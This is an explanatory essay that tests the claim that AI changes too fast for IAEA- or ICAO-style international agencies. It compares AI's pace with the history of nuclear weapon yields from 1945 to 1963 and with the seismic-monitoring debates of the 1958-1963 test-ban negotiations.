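# How fast AI is changing compared with nuclear weapons, missiles and jet aircraft

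## What is being compared: technologies, agencies and measures of pace

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance argue that AI changes too fast for an agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and civil aviation. The nuclear agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up by governments in 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and runs safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to military programmes. The aviation agency is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations (UN) body established by the Chicago Convention of 1944. ICAO sets technical standards in the treaty's annexes. Member states apply them or report where they depart from them, and national regulators enforce the standards.

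Anyone who argues this way also assumes that nuclear weapons, missiles and jet aircraft changed slowly enough for treaties, inspectors and safety rules to keep up. That assumption can be tested against dates and measurements. The nuclear comparison is complicated because the IAEA never governed the design of weapons in the states that own them. Its inspectors track uranium and plutonium through civil facilities. Separate treaties between governments covered some warheads and missiles, and no agreement covered the rest.

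### The proposals of 2023 and the objection from speed

On 22 May 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most capable AI systems would probably need "something like an IAEA". This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment for any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. Three weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a press conference that he would welcome a UN agency for AI and suggested the IAEA as a model (Fortune, 2023). In his opening remarks, he had said that new technology was moving "at warp speed" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*).

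Two papers that summer used aviation as a model for governing AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed ICAO among the bodies an AI standard-setter could resemble. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) developed a detailed version, in which an International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies. Each state would regulate the firms on its own territory, and certified states would refuse goods from uncertified ones if AI had been used in the supply chain. Trager and colleagues expected national regulators to respond quickly to violations. They wanted governments to agree on the structure of the regime within six months of a summit and to develop the standards separately.

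*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) states the objection most clearly. It compares several existing bodies as models for governing AI and judges both the IAEA and ICAO unable to match AI's pace. It reports that research projects coordinated by the IAEA take one to two years, at best, to produce results, and that a proposal for a new ICAO standard takes two years on average to pass. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 11 to 64 times longer in two years.

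The ICAO figure bears directly on the question. The IAEA figure is weaker evidence, because OpenAI proposed inspectors and auditors, and the length of a research project is a poor measure of how fast an inspector works. Inspectors may also not need to follow every technical advance. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that tiny traces of these reveal secret work. A better warhead still needs these materials, so an agency that counts them can do its job even if it is far behind on warhead design. OpenAI hoped that tracking computing power and energy use could help in a similar way for AI. Hausenloy and Dennis accept that specialised chips resemble uranium in this respect, but they doubt that countries would readily open their data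 centres to inspectors.

Researchers seem to mention the objection from speed often, but it is hard to establish how widely they share it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The review lists the speed of AI progress among the differences that researchers "consistently highlight", along with AI's basis in software, the leading role of private companies, the difficulty of verification and the lack of agreement about risks. It does not count the works that mention speed, and it names few authors for the point. It cites Hausenloy and Dennis for the argument that AI moves faster than institutions, Sepasspour for AI's fast and uncertain development, and a handful of others, including Cha, Chesterman, and Law and Ho, for the difficulty of monitoring software that evolves rapidly.

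Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite such differences. Hatz says scholars also use nuclear history to borrow concepts, to find out what will fail and to make ambitious proposals possible to discuss, and that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike.

Other critics of the agency models put little or no weight on speed, so their objections would stand even if the argument from speed were wrong. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model mainly because AI is intangible and general-purpose. They mention its fast progress only when they recommend something closer to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency whose member states revise its radio rules at regular conferences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the search for a single institution had faded in less than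 a year, and attributed this to geopolitics and the variety of problems and actors. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) concludes that existing models will not simply transfer, chiefly because AI is autonomous, keeps evolving and affects so many fields at once.

### Four meanings of pace

Hausenloy and Dennis make four claims about pace without distinguishing them, though each needs a different measurement. They write that the state of the art in AI would advance significantly during one IAEA research project, that models from the frontier of a year ago are already outdated, that those models are now widely accessible, and that recent treaty talks on migration and the oceans failed or dragged on for years.

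| Sense of pace | What one measures | Whose work it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in performance | The rise of a measured quantity, such as a bomb's explosive yield or a missile's range | Negotiators who wrote a fixed limit into a rule |
| Design cycle | The time from one working design to the next that replaces or clearly improves on it | Officials who must test or certify each design |
| Deployment speed | How quickly a finished design comes into actual use | Regulators who want to stop or recall it |
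| Regime lag | The time between a technical breakthrough and an international agreement or agency that governs it | Everyone exposed to the technology in the meantime |

A technology can change quickly by one measure and slowly by another. A manufacturer that releases a slightly better aircraft every two years has a short design cycle but slow growth in performance. A weapons laboratory can test a bomb hundreds of times more powerful than its predecessor and still not have a weapon that an aircraft can carry. The United Nations panel notes that electricity took decades to reach most households. For much of that time, the obstacle was wiring streets and houses, regardless of progress in generators. Software can spread much faster because a company can make a finished program available to millions of people immediately.

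Unlike the other measures, regime lag measures what governments do. A long lag may mean that the technology advanced quickly. It may also mean that two rivals refused to let each other's inspectors in, which would delay an agreement even on a technology that had hardly changed in twenty years.

### Doubling times and S-shaped curves

To compare quantities as different as megatons and lines of code, one can ask how long each takes to double:

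doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(end value ÷ start value)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose engineers raise the thrust of a hypothetical rocket engine from 10 units to 80 in six years. The ratio is 8, or three doublings, and the formula gives 6 × 0.693 ÷ 2.079, or two years per doubling.

Suppose the engine then improves from 80 units to 100 over the following six years. The doubling time for that second period is 18.6 years. For the whole twelve years, from 10 units to 100, it is 3.6 years. All three figures are correct, so someone could choose among them to make the engine's progress look fast or slow. The formula uses only the two end values, so it gives a steady rate of growth even when the actual growth was uneven.

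This invented engine follows an S-shaped curve, as many technologies do on any single measure. Progress is slow while few people know how to build the thing, then steep, and then levels off as designers reach a limit of physics, cost or demand. The usual formula is the logistic function, P(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where P is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and m is the date when performance passes half the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is k × (1 − P ÷ L), so the doubling time far below the ceiling is close to ln 2 ÷ k. The doubling time implied by the current growth rate is twice as long at half the ceiling and ten times as long at nine-tenths.

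The early part of a logistic curve is nearly identical to exponential growth with no ceiling, so early data cannot reveal where the ceiling L lies, or whether there is one. Comparing the current rates of a young technology and a mature one therefore mostly shows that one is young. A fairer comparison is between their steep phases. Even then, one measure of a technology can plateau while another keeps improving, as when aircraft cruising speed stops rising but fuel consumption per passenger continues to fall.

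The choice of measure can change the answer as much as the choice of dates. If a system improves from 90% correct answers to 99% in one year, its score has grown by a tenth, which gives a doubling time of about seven years. Its error rate has fallen tenfold, from 10% to 1%, which means it halved roughly every three and a half months.

Comparisons of how fast people take up new technologies have a similar problem. The United Nations panel compares the roughly 15 years the World Wide Web took to reach a billion users with the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million, a tenth as many. The panel also reports that over a billion people were using conversational AI every week by July 2026, a little more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Measured to a billion users in both cases, AI was about four times as fast as the Web, or somewhat more. That difference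 is still large, though much smaller than the first comparison suggests, and AI companies could use the Web to deliver their product.

Regime lag depends heavily on the starting date. The IAEA was founded 19 years after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, but only 12 years after the first bomb test in 1945. Hatz notes that several scholars treat the years between those two events as the closest match to AI's present, when experts expect a more powerful technology that nobody has yet built. On that view, the lag for advanced AI has barely begun. Counting from the 1950s, when researchers first used the name "artificial intelligence", gives a lag of about seventy years so far.

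### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Policy scholars speak of a "pacing problem" when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes popularized the idea in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), which contrasts the exponential growth of technology with the incremental change of social, economic and legal systems. The gap does harm when regulators apply rules written for older technology or have no rules that cover the new one. A participant quoted in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) called the pacing problem probably the greatest challenge in governing AI.

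The gap between AI and the institutions that govern it depends on how fast each changes, but people who discuss it tend to look only at AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, agrees that cooperation on AI has stalled partly because international institutions lack the speed and technical capacity to keep up. But the first reason it gives is the rivalry between the United States and China, and it also cites weak enforcement powers and companies that know far more than their regulators. Most of these problems would obstruct an agreement even if AI progress slowed sharply.

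The Collingridge dilemma is an older and in some ways harder problem. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can steer a technology easily early in its life, but nobody can foresee its effects until many people use it. By then, firms, workers and whole industries depend on the technology as it is, and governments lack the power to change it. The United Nations panel describes the same problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may get the evidence they need too late to act on it.

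Passing laws overnight would solve the pacing problem, but legislators would still not know what to put in them. Deployment speed matters most for Collingridge's dilemma because it determines how long governments have between the first solid evidence of harm and the technology's widespread use. For some AI models, that interval may be close to zero. Once a developer publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone can copy and run it, and no authority can recall the copies.

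Collingridge advised introducing technologies in small steps, keeping them flexible and limiting the consequences of mistakes, so that change stays near the speed at which people learn. OpenAI's 2023 proposal similarly raises the possibility of an agreement to limit how much the capability of frontier AI may grow each year, which would make pace one of the things an agency governs.

Speed can also be a reason to build an agency soon. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, put speed first among four problems that they think call for an international AI agency, and they would let a coalition of willing states begin without waiting for a universal treaty. Altman said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA. *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, published by Just Security, shares the aim but objects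 to the timetable, because by its estimate the IAEA itself took about a decade to create. It proposes that national AI safety institutes first commit to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from an AI system crosses a border.

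## Nuclear weapon designs from 1945 to 1963

By the time the IAEA opened in 1957, American designers had raised the yield of their largest explosion about 700-fold since 1945. Yield is the energy a nuclear weapon releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton (kt) equals a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton (Mt) a million. More than half of the growth, counted in doublings, came within eighteen months in 1951 and 1952. By 1963 yield had stopped growing, and designers were working on other problems.

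### The jump of 1945

Both bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. *U.S. DEPLOYED NUCLEAR/THERMONUCLEAR WEAPONS* (2024) lists the Hiroshima bomb, Little Boy, at 15 kt and 8,900 pounds, and the Nagasaki bomb, Fat Man, at 21 kt and 10,300 pounds. A single aircraft could carry either bomb. Matching Fat Man's energy with TNT would have taken about 4,500 bombers, each carrying a load as heavy as Fat Man.

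AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, used these bombs as a test case for sudden progress. Its researcher Katja Grace called them "something like 6000 years of progress in one step" (Grace (2015)). She compared explosives by how much TNT it takes to match the power of one unit of their weight. By that measure, the best explosives had doubled in power less than twice in 1,100 years, and the first nuclear weapons then added more than eleven doublings. At roughly 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would take about 6,000 years.

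AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a current figure of about 7,000 years. The figure is still more than 3,000 years if one assumes a straight-line trend or leaves out the early data point for gunpowder. The method slightly understates the jump because it counts the whole weight of Fat Man but only the weight of the explosive in conventional bombs.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offers a guess about why nothing came between chemical explosives and nuclear bombs. Nuclear reactions release on the order of 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and no known energy source fills the gap. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could have started with a weak nuclear bomb and improved it. One reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only about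 10 tons. That weapon shows that small yields are possible, but not that they would have been easier to build first.

The jump disappears when measured by explosive power per dollar, and the atomic bomb was, if anything, worse than conventional explosives. AI Impacts put the price of TNT in 1920 at about $10,500 per ton, in 2014 dollars, and ammonium nitrate at about $5,600 for the same energy. Each additional Fat Man bomb cost around $335 million, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime programme over the first nine bombs gives $111,000 per ton.

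AI Impacts describes this evidence as weak. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear price covers a complete bomb and comes from an anecdote. There is also no long series of prices from which to calculate a trend. But the price of TNT would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to produce a jump like the one in power per kilogram, which seems very unlikely. The atomic bomb let one aircraft do the work of thousands, even though its price per ton of explosive was similar or somewhat higher.

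In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) also warned against expecting a similar jump in AI, because the nuclear jump came from a move from one natural source of energy to another, which "has no obvious analog in AI". The jump was also a single event, so any measure of how fast designers could improve nuclear weapons has to start after it.

### From the fission bomb to the hydrogen bomb

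The first improvements required little new science. During the war, designers had set aside more efficient designs because simpler ones were more certain to work. In April and May 1948, the United States tested new designs in three explosions of 37, 49 and 18 kilotons at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. According to *Operation SANDSTONE*, a history of the tests, the main purpose was to use scarce uranium and plutonium more efficiently, so that the same supply would make more bombs. The country had only 13 nuclear weapons in mid-1947.

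In May 1951, two tests introduced fusion, the joining of light atoms, which releases more energy per kilogram than fission. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *75 Years of Weapons Advances* (2019) describes both. George, at 225 kt, was the largest explosion yet and the first to produce thermonuclear fusion. Item, two weeks later, tested "boosting", in which a little fusion speeds up the fission reaction and gets more energy from the same material. Item yielded only 45.5 kt, less than the best result of 1948, so a chart of record yields would omit it. But boosting became a standard part of American weapons because it let designers shrink the fission stage of a hydrogen bomb.

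A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger release of energy in a second stage containing fusion fuel. American scientists had thought of such a weapon before they finished the first atomic bomb. By October 1944 they were calculating the effects of a 100 Mt version (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). But nobody had a workable design until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in the spring of 1951. The United States tested it about eighteen months later, on 1 November 1952 local time, in a device called Mike, which yielded 10.4 Mt.

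Mike weighed 82 tons, so no aircraft could have carried it. It was still about thirty times as powerful per kilogram as Fat Man. Sixteen months later, in the spring of 1954, the Castle test series produced hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver. The series showed that a megaton-class weapon could be lighter than Fat Man. It could weigh under 10,000 pounds, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents.

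The Soviet Union and Britain followed the same path:

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fission explosion | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1952 |
| First test that used some fusion | May 1951 | August 1953 | May 1956 |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb in the megaton range | November 1952 | November 1955 | November 1957 |
| Largest test | 15 Mt, March 1954 | 50 Mt, October 1961 | 3 Mt, April 1958 |

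The United States took a little over seven years to get from its first fission explosion to a two-stage hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took a little over six and Britain about five. The Soviet Union had received intelligence about early American work on the hydrogen bomb, though Wellerstein thinks its scientists arrived at the two-stage design independently. The Soviet Union and Britain dropped their first two-stage bombs from aircraft, whereas the first American device weighed 82 tons and could not be delivered that way. The Soviet bomb came less than two years after the first deliverable American design, which was tested in March 1954.

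### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American scientists set off Bravo, the first explosion of the Castle series, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, two to three times what its designers had expected, and remains the largest American test. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the expected yield at five to six megatons, the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) at six, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* at six to seven.

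Radioactive debris from Bravo fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and the public reaction helped start the campaign for a test ban. The contamination was severe partly because of the error in the yield and partly because Bravo exploded on an islet in a coral reef, where the fireball threw up enormous quantities of contaminated coral and sand. The 50 Mt Soviet bomb of 1961 caused much less severe contamination because its fireball never touched the ground.

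Reactions in a common form of lithium in the fuel contributed little to Bravo's yield, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024). The paper rejects the explanation in many histories, including the one from Brookings, that the designers failed to see how much this lithium would add. Bates and Chadwick, both Los Alamos scientists, used modern computer codes, and at their request colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other American weapons design laboratory, checked the finding independently with their own codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the figures for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think the real cause may never be fully understood. Work was moving so quickly in the mid-1950s that little documentation survives of how the designers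 resolved the discrepancy between the predicted and actual yields.

Designers also overestimated some yields. Another device in the Castle series fizzled in April 1954. Livermore's first nuclear test, in March 1953, left more than half of the tower that held the device standing. "We didn't know what the hell we were doing," said one American weapons designer quoted by the National Security Archive.

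Designers were building new kinds of weapon faster than they were learning to predict their yields. Officials deciding how large an area to clear before the Bravo test relied on a yield forecast that was less than half the true figure, and no outside body had better information. The error mattered to the people living downwind, although it was small compared with the growth in yields over the previous three years.

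### Compact warheads and the largest bomb

After 1954, the most important improvement was that weapons became lighter. In July 1956, at a Navy-sponsored study on anti-submarine warfare, Edward Teller said that nuclear warheads would soon be small and light enough for ordinary torpedo tubes, and that a much lighter one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years. The laboratories had not demonstrated anything close to this. When someone asked whether the idea could also serve the Navy's ballistic missile programme, Teller replied, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" The Navy then planned its Polaris missile around a warhead that did not yet exist.

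According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the government assigned the Polaris warhead to Livermore in August 1957, with the first missiles due in 1963 and full capability in 1965. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite that October, officials moved the date up to 1960. The first submarine with a full set of sixteen armed missiles went to sea on 15 November 1960, three years and three months after the assignment. Most later American strategic weapons use small, light designs that descend from this warhead, according to the laboratory's own history (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2002).

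The Soviet Union instead pursued a very large bomb in 1961. On 10 July, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists to prepare for new tests, and they proposed a 100 Mt bomb. They exploded it less than four months later, on 30 October, at half that yield. Andrei Sakharov, who managed the project, had reduced the yield to limit the fallout. The bomb, now known as the Tsar Bomba, weighed about 27,000 kilograms and hung partly outside the aircraft that carried it.

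Leonid Feoktistov, a scientist at a rival Soviet laboratory, dismissed the bomb as "just about an increase in weight and size". Three of its designers disagreed, and pointed out that it might well have failed to reach the intended yield. The bomb used newer and more efficient design principles, but the team saved time by reusing a casing built for an earlier Soviet bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 Mt, which was ready in the autumn of 1956 but never tested. The date of the record therefore depended as much on Khrushchev's politics as on progress in design.

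A voluntary pause in testing, from late 1958 until September 1961, had also held designers back. Both sides then hurried to try out their ideas before a treaty could stop them. In 1962 nuclear powers carried out 178 test explosions, about one every two days and the most in any year, according to *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing* (2026).

### Two doubling times

The largest yield rose from 21 kt with Fat Man to 15,000 kt with Castle Bravo 8.56 years later, a factor of 714 (natural logarithm 6.57).

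doubling time = 8.56 × 0.693 ÷ 6.57 = 0.90 years, or about 11 months

This is an average over a very uneven period:

| Period | Largest yield tested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 to April 1948 | 21 kt to 49 kt | 27 months |
| April 1948 to May 1951 | 49 kt to 225 kt | 17 months |
| May 1951 to November 1952 | 225 kt to 10.4 Mt | 3 months |
| November 1952 to March 1954 | 10.4 Mt to 15 Mt | 30 months |
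| March 1954 to October 1961 | 15 Mt to 50 Mt | 53 months |

Between Fat Man and Bravo the yield doubled about nine and a half times. Five and a half of those doublings came with the step from George to Mike, which depended on one idea, the two-stage design. Extending the trend of 1945 to 1951 would have given an estimate of about half a megaton for the end of 1952, when the actual yield was about ten. Extending the trend of the next eighteen months would have overestimated later yields by even more.

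The yield of the largest test is also a poor guide to what an air force can use, as Mike's weight shows. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, therefore compares weapons by yield per kilogram, which gives a rough idea of how good a design is without any knowledge of how it works. Little Boy produced 15 kt from 4,400 kilograms, or 0.0034 kt per kilogram. The most efficient weapon that the United States ever stockpiled was the B41 bomb (also called the Mark 41), with a yield of about 25 Mt. Grace puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the power of TNT by weight, or 5 kt per kilogram, which fits the B41. That is about 1,470 times the figure for Little Boy, after fifteen years:

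doubling time = 15 × 0.693 ÷ 7.29 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months

The US government has never formally declassified the B41's exact yield, and it never tested the bomb at full strength. One document, which officials may have released by mistake, gives 23 Mt. Using that figure would lengthen the doubling time by about a week, and starting from Fat Man instead of Little Boy would lengthen it by less than a month.

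These figures show that nuclear weapons changed quickly for at least the first fifteen years. A limit on yield that seemed generous in early 1951 would have been far too low by the end of 1952. New designs also entered service quickly. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts 63 types of nuclear weapon that have entered the American stockpile, and the United States stopped developing new ones in 1991. On average, a new type arrived about every nine months from 1945 to 1991, though two laboratories were working in parallel and many types were variations on existing ones.

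### Why yields stopped rising

The largest nuclear test was in 1961, and the weapons in service have since become much less powerful. The most powerful American weapon today has a yield of 1.2 Mt, about a twentieth of the B41's. The combined yield of all American weapons peaked at about 20,000 Mt in 1960 and is now probably about 2,000 Mt.

The main military reason was that a blast spreads in three dimensions, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield. Wellerstein puts the radius of moderate damage at 9.4 miles for a 10 Mt bomb and 20.3 miles for a 100 Mt bomb. Ten times the yield damages about 4.6 times the area, so ten 10 Mt bombs whose circles of damage do not overlap cover more than twice as much ground as one 100 Mt bomb. The argument is weaker for fires, because the range of heat damage grows faster with yield than the range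 of blast damage.

Weight grows roughly in proportion to yield. In 1963 American officials asked for the largest bomb that a B-52 could carry and that could be developed without further nuclear tests. The laboratories offered a scaled-up B41 of 50 Mt, or perhaps 65 Mt, that would weigh 35,000 pounds. It would have filled the bomb bay of a B-52, which could already carry two ordinary B41s, and the first one would not have been ready until 1966.

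The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped the development of larger weapons by confining tests to underground sites, where very large weapons could not be tested. The fireball of a 50 Mt explosion has a radius of about three miles, and the deepest mine in the world is only two and a half miles deep. Designers could still improve smaller weapons through underground tests.

It is less clear whether designers had also reached a technical limit. The weapons designer Theodore Taylor wrote in 1987 that the best strategic warheads had achieved about 6 kt per kilogram, hardly more than the B41, and that this was probably close to the practical limit. In theory, fission can release 17 kt per kilogram of fuel and fusion 50, but a bomb blows itself apart before all its fuel reacts. But Wellerstein found that American officials thought in 1962 that they might be able to build a 50 Mt bomb weighing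 only 4,500 kilograms, or 11 kt per kilogram. They never built it, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right.

Some officials still wanted very large bombs. The Defense Department believed they were much better at destroying deep bunkers, and for about a decade after the treaty the United States kept special casings ready in case atmospheric tests resumed. Yields therefore levelled off partly by choice. Governments had found that more power brought little military benefit for its weight, and they accepted a treaty that made further growth very difficult.

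### Smaller, safer and more accurate weapons

The W76, a submarine missile warhead that Los Alamos designed in the 1970s, has a yield of 100 kt and weighs 164 kilograms. It is almost five times as powerful as Fat Man at less than 4% of the weight. It yields only about 0.6 kt per kilogram, roughly an eighth of the B41's figure. Yield and yield per kilogram both understate the advance, because the W76's designers were trying to fit a useful explosion into a small package, which is harder than making a large bomb efficient. Wellerstein notes that every American weapon under 1,000 kilograms with a yield between 100 kt and a megaton dates from after 1962, and thinks that year's tests probably produced the necessary advances.

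Better accuracy made these smaller yields acceptable. By the same cube-root rule, a missile that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield to produce the same blast pressure there. With this improvement in guidance, a 125 kt warhead could replace a one-megaton warhead, and the weight saved could go towards more warheads or a longer range.

Safety improved more slowly. In the mid-1950s Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, visited an Air Force base and was alarmed by how casually airmen handled nuclear weapons. He wondered whether a bomb that fell on the tarmac could produce a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos then made "one-point safety" a design goal, meaning that a weapon should produce no nuclear yield if an accident sets off its ordinary explosive at any single point. Early tests gave puzzling results and the pause in testing prevented larger ones, so the laboratory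 began running very small experiments in January 1960. By April it had answered the most urgent questions.

Los Alamos also began research in the 1950s on explosives that would not go off by accident. It eventually produced one that burns without exploding when heated and does not react when a bullet strikes it. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, three weapons that the United States first deployed in the 1980s have the most modern safety features, including explosives of this kind. Designers took about three decades to bring the safer explosives from early research into those weapons, compared with less than nine years to go from Fat Man to a deliverable hydrogen bomb.

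## The test ban talks of 1954 to 1963 and the science they depended on

On 2 April 1954, a month after the Castle Bravo test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called on the nuclear powers to stop testing while they worked towards disarmament. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that left out underground tests. For much of those nine years, negotiators based their drafts on estimates of the smallest secret explosion that instruments could detect. The estimates changed several times during the talks, so the test ban is a good case for checking whether technology moved too fast for diplomacy.

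### Why governments turned to scientists

At first, American negotiators wanted a working control system before any ban, while the Soviet government wanted the ban first because it suspected that inspections without a ban would serve as cover for spying. At talks in London in 1957, Soviet negotiators made some concessions, accepting control posts on Soviet territory and a British suggestion that technical experts study how to monitor a ban (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

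That September the United States exploded Rainier, a 1.7 kt device, under the Nevada desert, in the first nuclear test that kept all its radioactive products underground. Testing this way avoided fallout, but it also left other countries without the debris that gave the surest proof of an explosion. They could detect such a test only by its seismic waves, and thousands of earthquakes a year produce similar waves.

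In early 1958 a US government working group under the physicist Hans Bethe studied whether a ban could work. According to the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the group found that a practical system could detect and identify tests in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small underground ones. The group had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, and none of its members was a seismologist.

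President Eisenhower's science advisers also thought a test ban would help the United States militarily. According to a formerly secret record of their committee, which the advocacy group ICAAD has put online, a ban would keep the country technically ahead for at least several years, and without one it would lose this lead. The advisers therefore saw fast progress in weapons as a reason to agree on a ban soon.

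On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower answered by proposing a meeting of experts. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but agreed in May. One American motive was to calm public opposition while that summer's tests went ahead, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history that draws on interviews with many participants.

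### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed fairly easily on using sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris to detect tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were much harder, because seismologists had to tell them apart from earthquakes.

The only method the Western experts trusted to tell explosions from earthquakes used the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first wave should push the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the first wave pulls the ground down at some stations. To use this difference, seismologists needed several stations close enough to record the first movement clearly above the background noise.

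A more sensitive network therefore needed more posts, and the experts considered three designs:

| Proposal | Control posts | Underground events it could detect and identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | 5% at 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt, by a Western estimate |
| American | About 650 | 90% at 1 kt |
| British | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 on ships | 90% at 5 kt, few at 1 kt |

Both sides accepted a network close to the British design. They expected it to leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5 kt explosion. The international control body could send inspectors to the site in such cases, but the experts did not specify how it would decide when to send them. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

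No government body in Washington had decided that 5 kt was good enough. James Fisk, who led the American scientists, tried to find out whether the British design carried an acceptable risk, but according to Jacobson and Stein he could not get an answer. Scientists with almost no instructions therefore had to decide how much cheating the United States could tolerate.

On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. All three powers hurried through extensive test series in the remaining two months. They had stopped by early November, and the pause lasted almost three years.

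### New data and the big hole

Hardtack II, the last American test series before the pause, damaged the agreement that had led to the pause. The series included seven or eight underground explosions, depending on the count. Two of them, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (about 19 kt), produced enough seismic data to check the experts' assumptions.

Seismologists measure seismic events by magnitude, a scale on which each whole step means a tenfold increase in ground movement. They had put Rainier at 4.25. The new tests showed that the seven stations behind this figure gave unusually strong readings, and that the analysts had ignored three nearby stations that recorded nothing. The corrected figure was 4.06. An explosion of a given yield therefore looked like a smaller earthquake than the experts had assumed, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. To be readable, the first movement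 of the ground also had to be three times as strong as the background noise, not twice, as the experts had assumed.

In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the network could identify 90% of events only down to about 20 kt. A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner then estimated how many earthquakes a year the network would fail to identify:

| Estimate | 5 kt and above | 10 kt and above | 20 kt and above |
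|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | 20 to 100 | No figure | No figure |
| Same network, new data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same network, better equipment | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The better equipment, mainly 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, would have recovered much, but not all, of the lost capability.

The second setback was theoretical. Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, asked scientists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, to think of ways to evade the network. Albert Latter of RAND found the most convincing one. In a normal underground test, the explosion crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated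 that this could shrink the signal by a factor of as much as 300, so a 300 kt explosion would look like one of 1 kt.

Bethe had argued at the Conference of Experts that a cavity could not muffle an explosion in this way. He supported a ban, but he accepted Latter's theory and helped present it to the Soviet delegation. The Berkner panel thought a muffling factor of about ten was more likely in practice. Tests with chemical explosives in early 1960 supported the theory, though the factor was well below 300.

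The muffling theory was sound physics, but it was a much weaker guide to what a government could do in secret. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of only 0.1 kt and expected digging it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it, even though they did not have to hide the work.

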